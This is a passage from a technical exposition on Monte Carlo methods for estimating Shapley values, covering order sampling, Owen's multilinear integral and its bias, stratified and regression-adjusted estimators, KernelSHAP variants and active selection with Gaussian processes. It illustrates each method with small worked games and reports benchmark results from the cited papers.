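No pairing of orders helps much in the last three games. If a player adds 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, the best possible pairing never makes him pivotal in both orders, which gives a correlation of −p/(1 − p). With 100 equal voters this is about −0.01, so the table's 0.97 is probably due to chance in the 1,000 runs. For the largest state in the Electoral College, with p ≈ 0.088, it is −0.097. Three orders do a little better than two. Illés and Kerényi moved the last 17 arrivals to the front, and then did so again, so that each state appeared once in each third of the order. With a million orders, this reduced the standard deviation by about 10 percent, the most that three orders can achieve.

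### Sets of well-spread orders

Reversing an order swaps the relative position of every two players, so the reversed order is as different as possible from the original. Mitchell and colleagues extended this idea from pairs of orders to larger sets and tried several ways of choosing orders that are far apart.

Two of the methods measure the similarity of two orders by counting the pairs of players they rank differently. Kernel herding chooses orders one at a time, each time drawing 25 random candidates and keeping the one least similar to the orders already chosen. In theory, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Sequential Bayesian quadrature chooses orders in a similar way but also weights them unequally in the average.

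The other two methods place the n! orders on a sphere in n − 1 dimensions, with each order opposite its reverse. For three players, the sphere is a circle and the six orders are the corners of a hexagon. The orthogonal method draws n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another, adds their opposites and takes the nearest order to each, giving 2(n − 1) orders. Each sampled order is equally likely to be any of the n! orders, so the estimate is unbiased. The last method takes its points from a Sobol sequence, a standard way to cover a space evenly.

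In the test games, the players were the input features of a machine-learning model, and the worth of a coalition was the model's average output when the features outside it took values from 100 other data rows. For six datasets with 8 to 107 features, Mitchell and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, for which a special algorithm computes the exact Shapley values. They measured the mean squared error on 10 rows per dataset and repeated each test 25 times.

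The first comparison was between older methods: independent orders, pairs of reversed orders, stratified sampling with optimum allocation, and two methods based on Owen's integral. Pairs of reversed orders had the lowest error in all six datasets. Stratified sampling did not run on the two largest datasets because it needs at least 2n² samples. Pairing would be expected to do well if the predictions depend mostly on single features and pairs of features, because it removes the variation that comes from them.

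On all six datasets, the orthogonal method did about as well as reversed pairs with small samples and better with larger ones. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 features but worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 and 107. The Sobol method did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six datasets. On eight photographs, each divided into 256 tiles, the Sobol method had the lowest estimated error every time, and the other new methods were not clearly better than reversed pairs.

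Mitchell and colleagues also calculated the discrepancy of each set of orders, a measure of uneven coverage that limits the error in any game. Under herding, going from 100 to 1,000 orders reduced the discrepancy from 0.059 to 0.013 for 10 players, a factor of 4.5, and from 0.084 to 0.026 for 200 players, a factor of 3.2. The second factor is about √10, the reduction expected from independent random orders, so herding's faster theoretical rate was not visible with 200 players. In that case, reversed pairs had almost the same discrepancy, 0.027, and took less than a hundredth of a second to generate, while herding took four minutes.

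### Random arrival times

Owen's integral replaces the random order with random arrival times. Let each player arrive at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All n! orders are then equally likely. If player i arrives at time q, each of the other players is already present with probability q, independently of the rest. Let e_i(q) be player i's average contribution to such a random coalition. Averaging over his arrival time gives

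φ_i = ∫₀¹ e_i(q) dq.

This agrees with the formula over coalitions. The other players present at time q are exactly a given coalition of size s with probability qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Integrating this over q from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the coalition's weight in that formula.

In the glove game, player 3 adds 1 when at least one of the other players is present, so e_3(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and the integral is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Player 1 adds 1 when player 3 is present and player 2 is not, so e_1(q) = q(1 − q), and the integral is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

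Owen derived the formula from the multilinear extension of a game, the function f(x₁, …, x_n) that gives the expected worth when each player j joins with probability x_j. The partial derivative of f with respect to x_i is player i's expected contribution. Player i's Shapley value is the integral of this derivative along the diagonal, where all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. The integrals for all the players sum to the total change in f, from v(∅) = 0 to v(N), which is another proof that the Shapley values sum to v(N).

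### The bias in Owen sampling

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turns the integral into a sampling method. The method takes equally spaced values of q from 0 to 1, draws two random coalitions for each, and averages the player's contributions. A second version uses only the values up to 1/2 and pairs each coalition with its complement.

The first version, called Owen sampling, is biased. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) proved this in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* with the three-player majority game. Each player has e(q) = 2q(1 − q), which equals 0, 1/2 and 0 at q = 0, 1/2 and 1. With these three values of q, the estimate averages 1/6, but the Shapley value is 1/3. In the glove game, the same grid gives an average of 7/12 for player 3 and 1/12 for each of the others, which add up to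 only 3/4 of the dollar.

Drawing more coalitions for each q does not reduce this error, because it comes from the grid. The first and last values of q represent only half as much of the interval as the others, but they get equal weight. A finer grid reduces the error. With Q values of q, player 1's estimate in the glove game averages 1/6 × (1 − 1/(Q − 1)), so it is 1 percent too low on average when Q = 101.

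The values of q can also have unequal weights. Simpson's rule gives 0, 1/2 and 1 the weights 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and it integrates polynomials up to the third degree exactly. Since e_i(q) has degree at most n − 1, the rule is exact for games of up to four players. In the glove game it gives player 3 an average of 4/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines Simpson's rule with strata for coalition size and proves that its estimator is unbiased for a semivalue, a value that weights coalitions by size alone. With a fixed set of probabilities, that semivalue is generally close to the Shapley value but not equal to it.

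### Unbiased versions

The simplest way to remove the bias is to draw q at random for every coalition, as in the version of Owen's method that *DU-Shapley* (2023) uses for comparison. Pollmann and Staudacher proved that this is unbiased but has no advantage over sampling random orders. A random q followed by a random coalition produces each coalition with exactly its Shapley weight, so the contributions have the same variance σ². The fixed grid does better in practice, probably because its regular spacing keeps the values of q from clustering in one part of the interval.

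Their second version keeps the regular spacing without the bias. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into as many equal slices as there are coalitions to draw, and picks q at random within each slice. This removes nearly all of the variance from the arrival time. But even for a fixed q, the number of players present varies, and so does the contribution. For example, if player 3 in the glove game arrives at time 1/2, no other player is present a quarter of the time.

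Their third version drops arrival times and stratifies directly by the number of players already present, which is the same as stratifying by position. It also reduces the number of evaluations that separate samples need. For each size from 0 to n, it draws the same number of random coalitions and evaluates each once. It then adds each player outside the coalition and removes each player inside it, starting from the drawn coalition each time. This gives n contributions for n + 1 evaluations, about as many as one pass through an order. On average, each player gets the same number of contributions for every size. But the estimates need not add up to v(N). If the coalition drawn in the glove game is {3}, players 1 and 2 each add 1 to it, and the contributions sum to 2.

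For the small games, we can calculate the variance of each method's estimate exactly. The figures are that variance multiplied by the number of contributions, so lower is better.

| Method | Glove game, player 3 | Glove game, player 1 | Majority game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | 0.222 | 0.139 | 0.222 |
| Orders paired with their reverses | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Arrival times in many slices | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
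| Equal samples for each position | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Optimum allocation | 0 | 0.028 | 0 |

Stratifying by position performs best in all three columns, but these games are well suited to it, because with so few players the position determines most of the contribution. In the ring of houses, stratifying halves the variance, while reversing the order removes more than 98 percent of it.

### Recent comparisons

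Pollmann and Staudacher compared the fixed grid, random q, slices, coalitions drawn with their Shapley weights, and strata by size, giving each method the same number of evaluations. They used five games: a runway game with 100 aircraft, a voting game with 50 players, and three games based on the predictions of machine learning models with 8 to 13 features. Each result was an average over 250 runs. Strata by size had the lowest mean squared error in every game. The slices and the fixed grid performed about equally, and both did better than random q, which performed the same as drawing coalitions with their Shapley weights.

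The winning method needs a minimum number of evaluations. In the runway game, its results start at about 70,000 evaluations, or seven coalitions of each size, because with fewer, some player often had no sampled contribution for some size. Pollmann and Staudacher did not test reversed orders, which had beaten an earlier form of stratification in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues. That earlier form did not share coalitions between players, so the two results do not show which method is better for the same number of evaluations. The Electoral College and ring examples suggest that the better method differs between games.

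Strata can also be defined by properties other than size. In *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases*, Alizad and Milani (2025) measured how much each row of a database contributes to the answer to a query. The rows are the players, and a coalition's worth is the query's answer on those rows alone. A query that combines a table of customers with a table of orders returns nothing if all the rows in the coalition are customers. Many coalitions of any given size therefore have a worth of 0, and sampling them wastes evaluations. Alizad and Milani group coalitions by the number of rows from each table instead of the total number. They also estimate the variance in each group during sampling and move later samples to the groups that vary most. On a standard set of test queries, both steps reduced the error, and the combination gave a lower error than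 either plain sampling or strata by size.

The same idea works in a market with 60 right gloves and 40 left ones, where what a player adds depends only on how many gloves of each kind are already there. For a player with a right glove, there are 60 × 41 = 2,460 such combinations. Their probabilities are easy to calculate, so one sample from each combination gives his value exactly.

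## Estimating the value from sampled coalitions

A pass through an order uses each coalition's worth for only two players. In the order 1, 3, 2 of the glove game, v({1, 3}) is used to compute the contributions of players 3 and 2. But it also appears in player 1's formula, and the exact algorithm adds it to or subtracts it from every player's total. With 100 players, order sampling leaves each evaluation unused for 98 of them.

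The waste matters most when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, as it often does in machine learning, where finding the worth of one coalition may mean running a model on some of its input features or training a new model on some of the data. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares methods by the number T of evaluations they use instead of the number of marginal contributions they sample.

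### Separating the worths with and without a player

The formula over coalitions averages differences, but we can average the two worths in each difference separately:

φ_i = Σ w_S v(S ∪ {i}) − Σ w_S v(S), with w_S = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

and both sums over the coalitions S without i. In a random order, the first sum is the mean worth of the coalition just after player i arrives, and the second is its mean worth just before. In the glove game the two means are:

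| Player | Mean worth with him | Mean worth without him | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Every coalition's worth counts toward one of a player's two means, depending on whether the coalition contains him. SVARM, a method by Kolpaczki and colleagues, uses this by alternating between two kinds of draw. It uses each coalition of the first kind to update the "with" means of all its members, and each coalition of the second kind to update the "without" means of all players outside it.

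A player's Shapley weights make every size equally likely among the coalitions that contain him. A random coalition of size s contains him with probability s/n, so the first kind of draw must pick small coalitions more often. It picks size s with probability 1/(sH_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The second kind picks size s with probability 1/((n − s)H_n). In both cases, the method then picks any coalition of that size with equal probability.

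With these sizes, a draw updates a given player's mean with probability 1/H_n, which is about 19 percent for 100 players. With 100,000 evaluations, each of a player's two means averages about 9,600 worths. Order sampling would give the player about 1,000 contributions from the same number of evaluations.

SVARM's estimates are unbiased. Let σ₊² and σ₋² be the variances of the worths that go into the two means, and let T′ be the number of evaluations left after a warm-up of 2n, which gives every mean its first sample. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance of a player's estimate is at most

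(2H_n/T′) × (σ₊² + σ₋²).

For order sampling, the variance of a player's estimate is about nσ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the player's marginal contribution. SVARM's bound grows much more slowly with the number of players if the variances stay the same, because H_n grows only like log n.

### The price of giving up differences

The variances differ, however. A marginal contribution subtracts two worths that are usually close together, so their common part cancels within each sample. SVARM estimates the two means from different coalitions, so the common part cancels only when it subtracts one estimated mean from the other.

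Suppose 100 workers each earn one dollar, whoever else is working. Every contribution is 1, so order sampling gives the right answer after a single order. But the worths range from 0 to 100, and σ₊² and σ₋² are each about 833. After 100,000 evaluations, SVARM's standard error is about 0.4, while the true value is 1. For 100 players, SVARM has a smaller variance than order sampling only if σ₊² + σ₋² is less than about 9.6 times σ².

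Unlike estimates from a sample of orders, these estimates also need not add up to v(N), and they generally do not give a null player 0, because his two means come from different draws.

Finite-sample guarantees show the same trade-off. Suppose worths lie between 0 and 1 and adding a player never lowers a worth. With 100 players, the Hoeffding-type bound for SVARM guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with probability 95 percent after about 5.9 million evaluations, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same for order sampling after about 1.8 million. With 1,000 players the figures are 8.6 million and 18.4 million, so SVARM's slower growth is an advantage only in large games.

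### Sorting the worths by size

Coalitions of the same size often have similar worths, so stratifying by size recovers much of the lost cancellation. Stratified SVARM keeps a separate "with" mean and "without" mean for each player and each coalition size, and averages over the sizes at the end. A sampled coalition of any size can then update the "with" mean of every member and the "without" mean of every other player.

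Kolpaczki and colleagues evaluate all coalitions of sizes 1, n − 1 and n exactly, which takes 2n + 1 evaluations, and then sample the sizes in between. Their bound on the variance is

(2 ln n/T′) × the sum of the within-size variances, divided by n,

where T′ again excludes the warm-up, which here includes the exact evaluations. With 100 players the warm-up takes 1,141 evaluations. The method also has to store a number of means proportional to n², which becomes a burden when there are thousands of players.

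The within-size variances are all 0 for the 100 workers, so the estimates are exact. The method works badly when coalitions of the same size have very different worths, for example when a few players matter far more than the rest.

Kolpaczki and colleagues compared their methods with order sampling and other estimators in three artificial games and three games from machine learning, repeating each run 100 times. The artificial games were a runway, a market for left and right shoes, and random sums of unanimity games. Stratified SVARM was clearly better than order sampling in all three, and a version that never draws the same coalition twice did better still. Plain SVARM rarely did as well as either. If the shoe market has equal numbers of left and right shoes, however, one order and its reverse are enough to give exact values.

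Each machine learning game had 14 players, which were the words of a movie review, the regions of an image, or the facts in a census record. The version without repeats was the first method of this averaging type to match KernelSHAP, the leading method at the time, which uses a different formula.

### The value as a least-squares fit

According to Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, this formula goes back to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau in 1988. Suppose we try to explain every worth by giving each player i a fixed share x_i and predicting that a coalition earns the sum of its members' shares. In most games no shares fit every coalition, so we look for the ones that fit best. Choose the x_i to minimize

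Σ μ(s) × [v(S) − the sum of x_i over the members of S]², with μ(s) = (n − 1)/(C(n, s) × s × (n − s)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions except ∅ and N, and the shares must add up to v(N). The best shares are the Shapley values.

In the glove game, μ is 1/3 for both sizes, so we can ignore it. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so they get the same share a, and player 3 gets 1 − 2a.

| Coalition | Worth | Sum of shares | Squared error |
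|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | a | a² |
| {2} | 0 | a | a² |
| {3} | 0 | 1 − 2a | (1 − 2a)² |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 2a | 4a² |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 − a | a² |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 − a | a² |

The squared errors add up to 12a² − 4a + 1, which is smallest at a = 4/24 = 1/6, so player 3 gets 2/3. The fit is poor, since the squared errors still add up to 2/3, but the shares are exactly the Shapley values.

To see why this works in every game, compare two players i and j. At the minimum, moving a little from j's share to i's must not change the total error. The coalitions that contain both players or neither are unaffected by the move, so we can pair up the rest as R ∪ {i} and R ∪ {j}, where R contains neither player and has r members. The condition becomes

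Σ μ(r + 1) × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j}) − (x_i − x_j)] = 0.

So x_i − x_j is a weighted average of the differences v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j}). The weight μ(r + 1) is proportional to r!(n − r − 2)!, as in the identity for φ_i − φ_j. Any two shares therefore differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. The shares also have the same total as the Shapley values, so they are the Shapley values.

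### KernelSHAP and leverage scores

The full least-squares problem has 2ⁿ − 2 terms, so it is no easier than the original formula. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, solves it for a random sample of the terms. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to μ(s), evaluates them, and finds the shares that best fit those worths while adding up to v(N).

Each worth influences all the shares, and the estimates always add up to v(N). If the game is additive, like the game of the 100 workers, the shares can fit every worth perfectly, and the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine them. In general, the error depends on how far the game is from additive. The estimates are biased, unlike those from sampled orders. Witter and Musco's earlier method, Leverage SHAP, keeps the same least-squares problem but draws the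 coalitions differently.

A term's leverage measures how strongly the fit at that term depends on the term's own data. Leaving out a term with high leverage can make the fit much worse, because the other terms don't supply the same information. In this problem a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s), so the leverages of all coalitions of one size add up to 1. Sampling in proportion to leverage therefore makes every size from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, and reweighting the sampled terms corrects for the uneven sampling. KernelSHAP draws size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), which favors very small and very large coalitions.

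A third choice, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the geometric mean of these two, with probabilities proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). For 100 players the probabilities are:

| Size of the coalition | KernelSHAP | Geometric mean | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 99 | 19.5% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Li, Yu and Low (*Adalina*, 2026) studied the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which averages weighted worths instead of solving for the best fit. They proved that the geometric mean minimizes the number of evaluations their guarantee requires when the worths stay within fixed limits. The guarantee requires more evaluations with the other two choices, by a factor that grows like ln n.

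### Pairing a coalition with its complement

Implementations of these methods often evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all other players. This corresponds to pairing an order with its reverse, since the players who arrive before a given point in the order arrive after it in the reverse.

In the least-squares problem, the two errors of a pair together pull the total share of S toward

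[v(S) + v(N) − v(N∖S)]/2,

which is halfway between what S can earn alone and what it adds to everyone else. In the glove game the targets are 0 for player 1, 0 for player 2 and 1/2 for player 3. They add up to only 1/2, and the best fit splits the missing 1/2 equally, giving 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If we sample only two of the three pairs, the missing amount goes entirely to the player we left out. Player 3 then gets 1, 1/2 or 1/2, depending on which pair is missing. These average 2/3, but in larger games the average of KernelSHAP's estimates is generally not exact.

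For the unbiased version, Li and colleagues worked out exactly when pairing helps. Pairing always helps if worths are never negative, but it can make the estimate worse if a coalition and its complement tend to have worths of opposite signs. In the Electoral College, pairing orders nearly doubled the variance, but pairing coalitions would reduce the error very slightly, because a coalition and its complement never both win, so the product of their worths is always 0.

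### Sampling only the remainder

Least squares works well when a sum of shares describes the game well. Witter and colleagues generalize this by allowing other descriptions and then correcting for their mistakes. Take any function f on coalitions whose Shapley values are easy to compute. By additivity,

φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f).

We compute the first term exactly and estimate the second from sampled coalitions. For each sampled coalition S, we multiply the remainder v(S) − f(S) by the weights from the exact algorithm, which are positive for members of S and negative for outsiders, and divide by the probability of drawing S. The variance depends on the squares of the remainders instead of the squares of the worths. If worths run from 0 to 100 but f is never off by more than 0.5, no squared remainder exceeds 0.25.

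Decision trees are a good choice for f. A decision tree predicts a coalition's worth using a series of yes-or-no questions about its members. The glove game can be written as a small tree. The first question is whether the coalition contains player 3. If not, it is worth 0. If so, the next question is whether it contains player 1. If it does, it is worth 1. Otherwise, it is worth 1 if it contains player 2 and 0 if it doesn't.

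Two of the tree's endpoints are worth 1, and we can treat each as a separate game.

- The first requires players 3 and 1, who get 1/2 each.
- The second requires players 3 and 2 and excludes player 1. Player 2 adds 1 if he arrives after player 3 and before player 1, which happens in 1/6 of orders, and the same holds for player 3 with the roles of 2 and 3 swapped. Player 1 destroys the gain if he arrives last, so he gets −1/3.

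Player 1's total is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, player 2's is 1/6 and player 3's is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. In general, an endpoint with value c that requires a players and excludes b others gives each required player c(a − 1)!b!/(a + b)! and each excluded player −c × a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. Only the players that appear in the questions matter, so the computation stays small even for sums of many large trees.

If the method fits f and estimates the remainder on the same coalitions, the remainder looks too small because f has adapted to those worths. Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the sample into ten parts, fit f on nine, estimate the remainder on the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part. This makes the estimates unbiased for any kind of function f. Without cross-fitting, if f is a sum of shares, the correction is 0 and the estimates are exactly those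 of Leverage SHAP.

### How much the adjustment gains

Witter and colleagues tested the method on models for eight datasets, with the input features as players and 40n evaluations per estimate. They divided the sum of the players' squared errors by the sum of their squared true values. This table gives the average of that ratio over the datasets, and the square root of the average, which is easier to interpret.

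| Method | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Order sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Sum of shares as f, cross-fitted | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Decision trees as f, cross-fitted | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

On average, the trees reduced the squared error by a factor of 11 compared with order sampling. They reduced it by a factor of about 245 on the Adult dataset of census records, but by only 4 percent on a dataset of real estate prices.

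In the best quarter of runs on the real estate data, order sampling's error was about 15 times lower than the trees', and it also did better in the best quarter of runs on two other datasets. The model's predictions may be almost additive in these cases, which would make order sampling nearly exact, while a tree's output changes in steps and can only approximate a steady sum. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP had higher median errors than order sampling on three of the eight datasets, and KernelSHAP's was 4.6 times higher on the breast tumor data.

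The trees also need enough data. They did worse than KernelSHAP with small budgets, but their advantage grew as the budget increased. Cross-fitting made the tree version more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons, some of them for values other than the Shapley value, but it took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to run.

### Subtracting the average worth

Fitting trees takes time, and methods that store a number for every player and coalition size run out of memory in very large games. Adalina is meant to get some of the benefit of adjustment while storing only a few numbers per player. It uses the simplest possible f, a constant.

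Subtracting the same constant from every worth does not change the Shapley values, because it does not change anyone's marginal contributions. Li and colleagues show that the best constant is the average worth under the sampling distribution, provided that sizes have the geometric-mean probabilities. The draws that estimate the Shapley values therefore also estimate this constant, with no extra evaluations. Reusing the draws makes the result slightly biased, but the bias disappears as T grows. The method needs a number of evaluations proportional to n ln(4/δ)/ε² to keep the square root of the sum of the players' squared errors below ε with probability 1 − δ.

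The tests used twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features. Most estimates used 1,000 evaluations per player, but those for the largest dataset used 20. Adalina performed consistently well for other semivalues, but the unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better for the Shapley value. That version subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size instead of a constant, which suits games where larger coalitions are worth more.

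For the 100 workers, subtracting one dollar per member leaves nothing to estimate. Subtracting the average worth of 50 leaves remainders of up to 49, and Adalina's standard error is about 0.3 per worker after 100,000 evaluations. Pairing each coalition with its complement would increase this error, because a coalition of 30 and its complement of 70 are equally far from the average on opposite sides, so the second evaluation adds no information.

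Li and colleagues did not include order sampling among their baselines, so we can't tell from their tests whether it or Adalina is better in practice. The workers' example suggests that Adalina does worse than order sampling when contributions vary much less than worths do. Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting any function of the coalition's size does not change the average of the estimates, and they suggest doing this to improve the method.

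### Choosing the next coalition

All these methods fix the probabilities for drawing coalitions in advance. If each evaluation takes hours, it may be worth using some computing time to decide which coalition to evaluate next. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the worth of every coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

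The model assumes that similar coalitions have similar worths. It computes the similarity of two coalitions by starting at 1 and multiplying by a factor below 1 for each player who belongs to only one of them. The method estimates these factors from the worths evaluated so far, so a player who has little effect on the worths gets a factor close to 1. Since the Shapley values are weighted sums of worths, the model's uncertainty about the worths determines its uncertainty about the Shapley values. The method evaluates the coalition with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values, updates the model and repeats.

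In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 earn 1 each, player 3 earns 0.01, and players 1 and 2 earn an extra 1 together. The learned factors are about 0.22 for players 1 and 2 and 0.94 for player 3. After the single players and the grand coalition have been evaluated, the method chooses {1, 2} next because it is more similar to the other two pairs than they are to each other. Evaluating it reduces the mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.0000055, while evaluating {1, 3} or {2, 3} would leave an error about 160 times larger. A method based only on coalition size would choose among the three pairs at random.

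When a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the three pairs are equally informative, so choosing among them gives the method no advantage.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using at most 512 evaluations. With 101 players, that is only enough for five passes through an order. The games covered the importance of features, training data and a learning algorithm's settings, as well as explanations of image classifiers. The baselines were order sampling, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and regression adjustment with trees, all with paired sampling. ShapleIG was at least as accurate as every baseline except over short ranges of the budget, where another method was slightly more accurate. In some games, only regression adjustment came close to ShapleIG's accuracy.

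Part of the gain came from the Gaussian process itself, since it also did well with coalitions sampled by leverage score. In the larger games, simpler ways of choosing coalitions did slightly better for the first 100 steps.

The drawback is the time needed to refit the model. Refitting took up to about 2 minutes per step in games with up to 16 players and up to about 25 minutes in the larger games, where the method refits only at some steps. If an evaluation takes one second, order sampling can make 1,500 evaluations during a 25-minute refit, nearly three times the largest budget in these tests.
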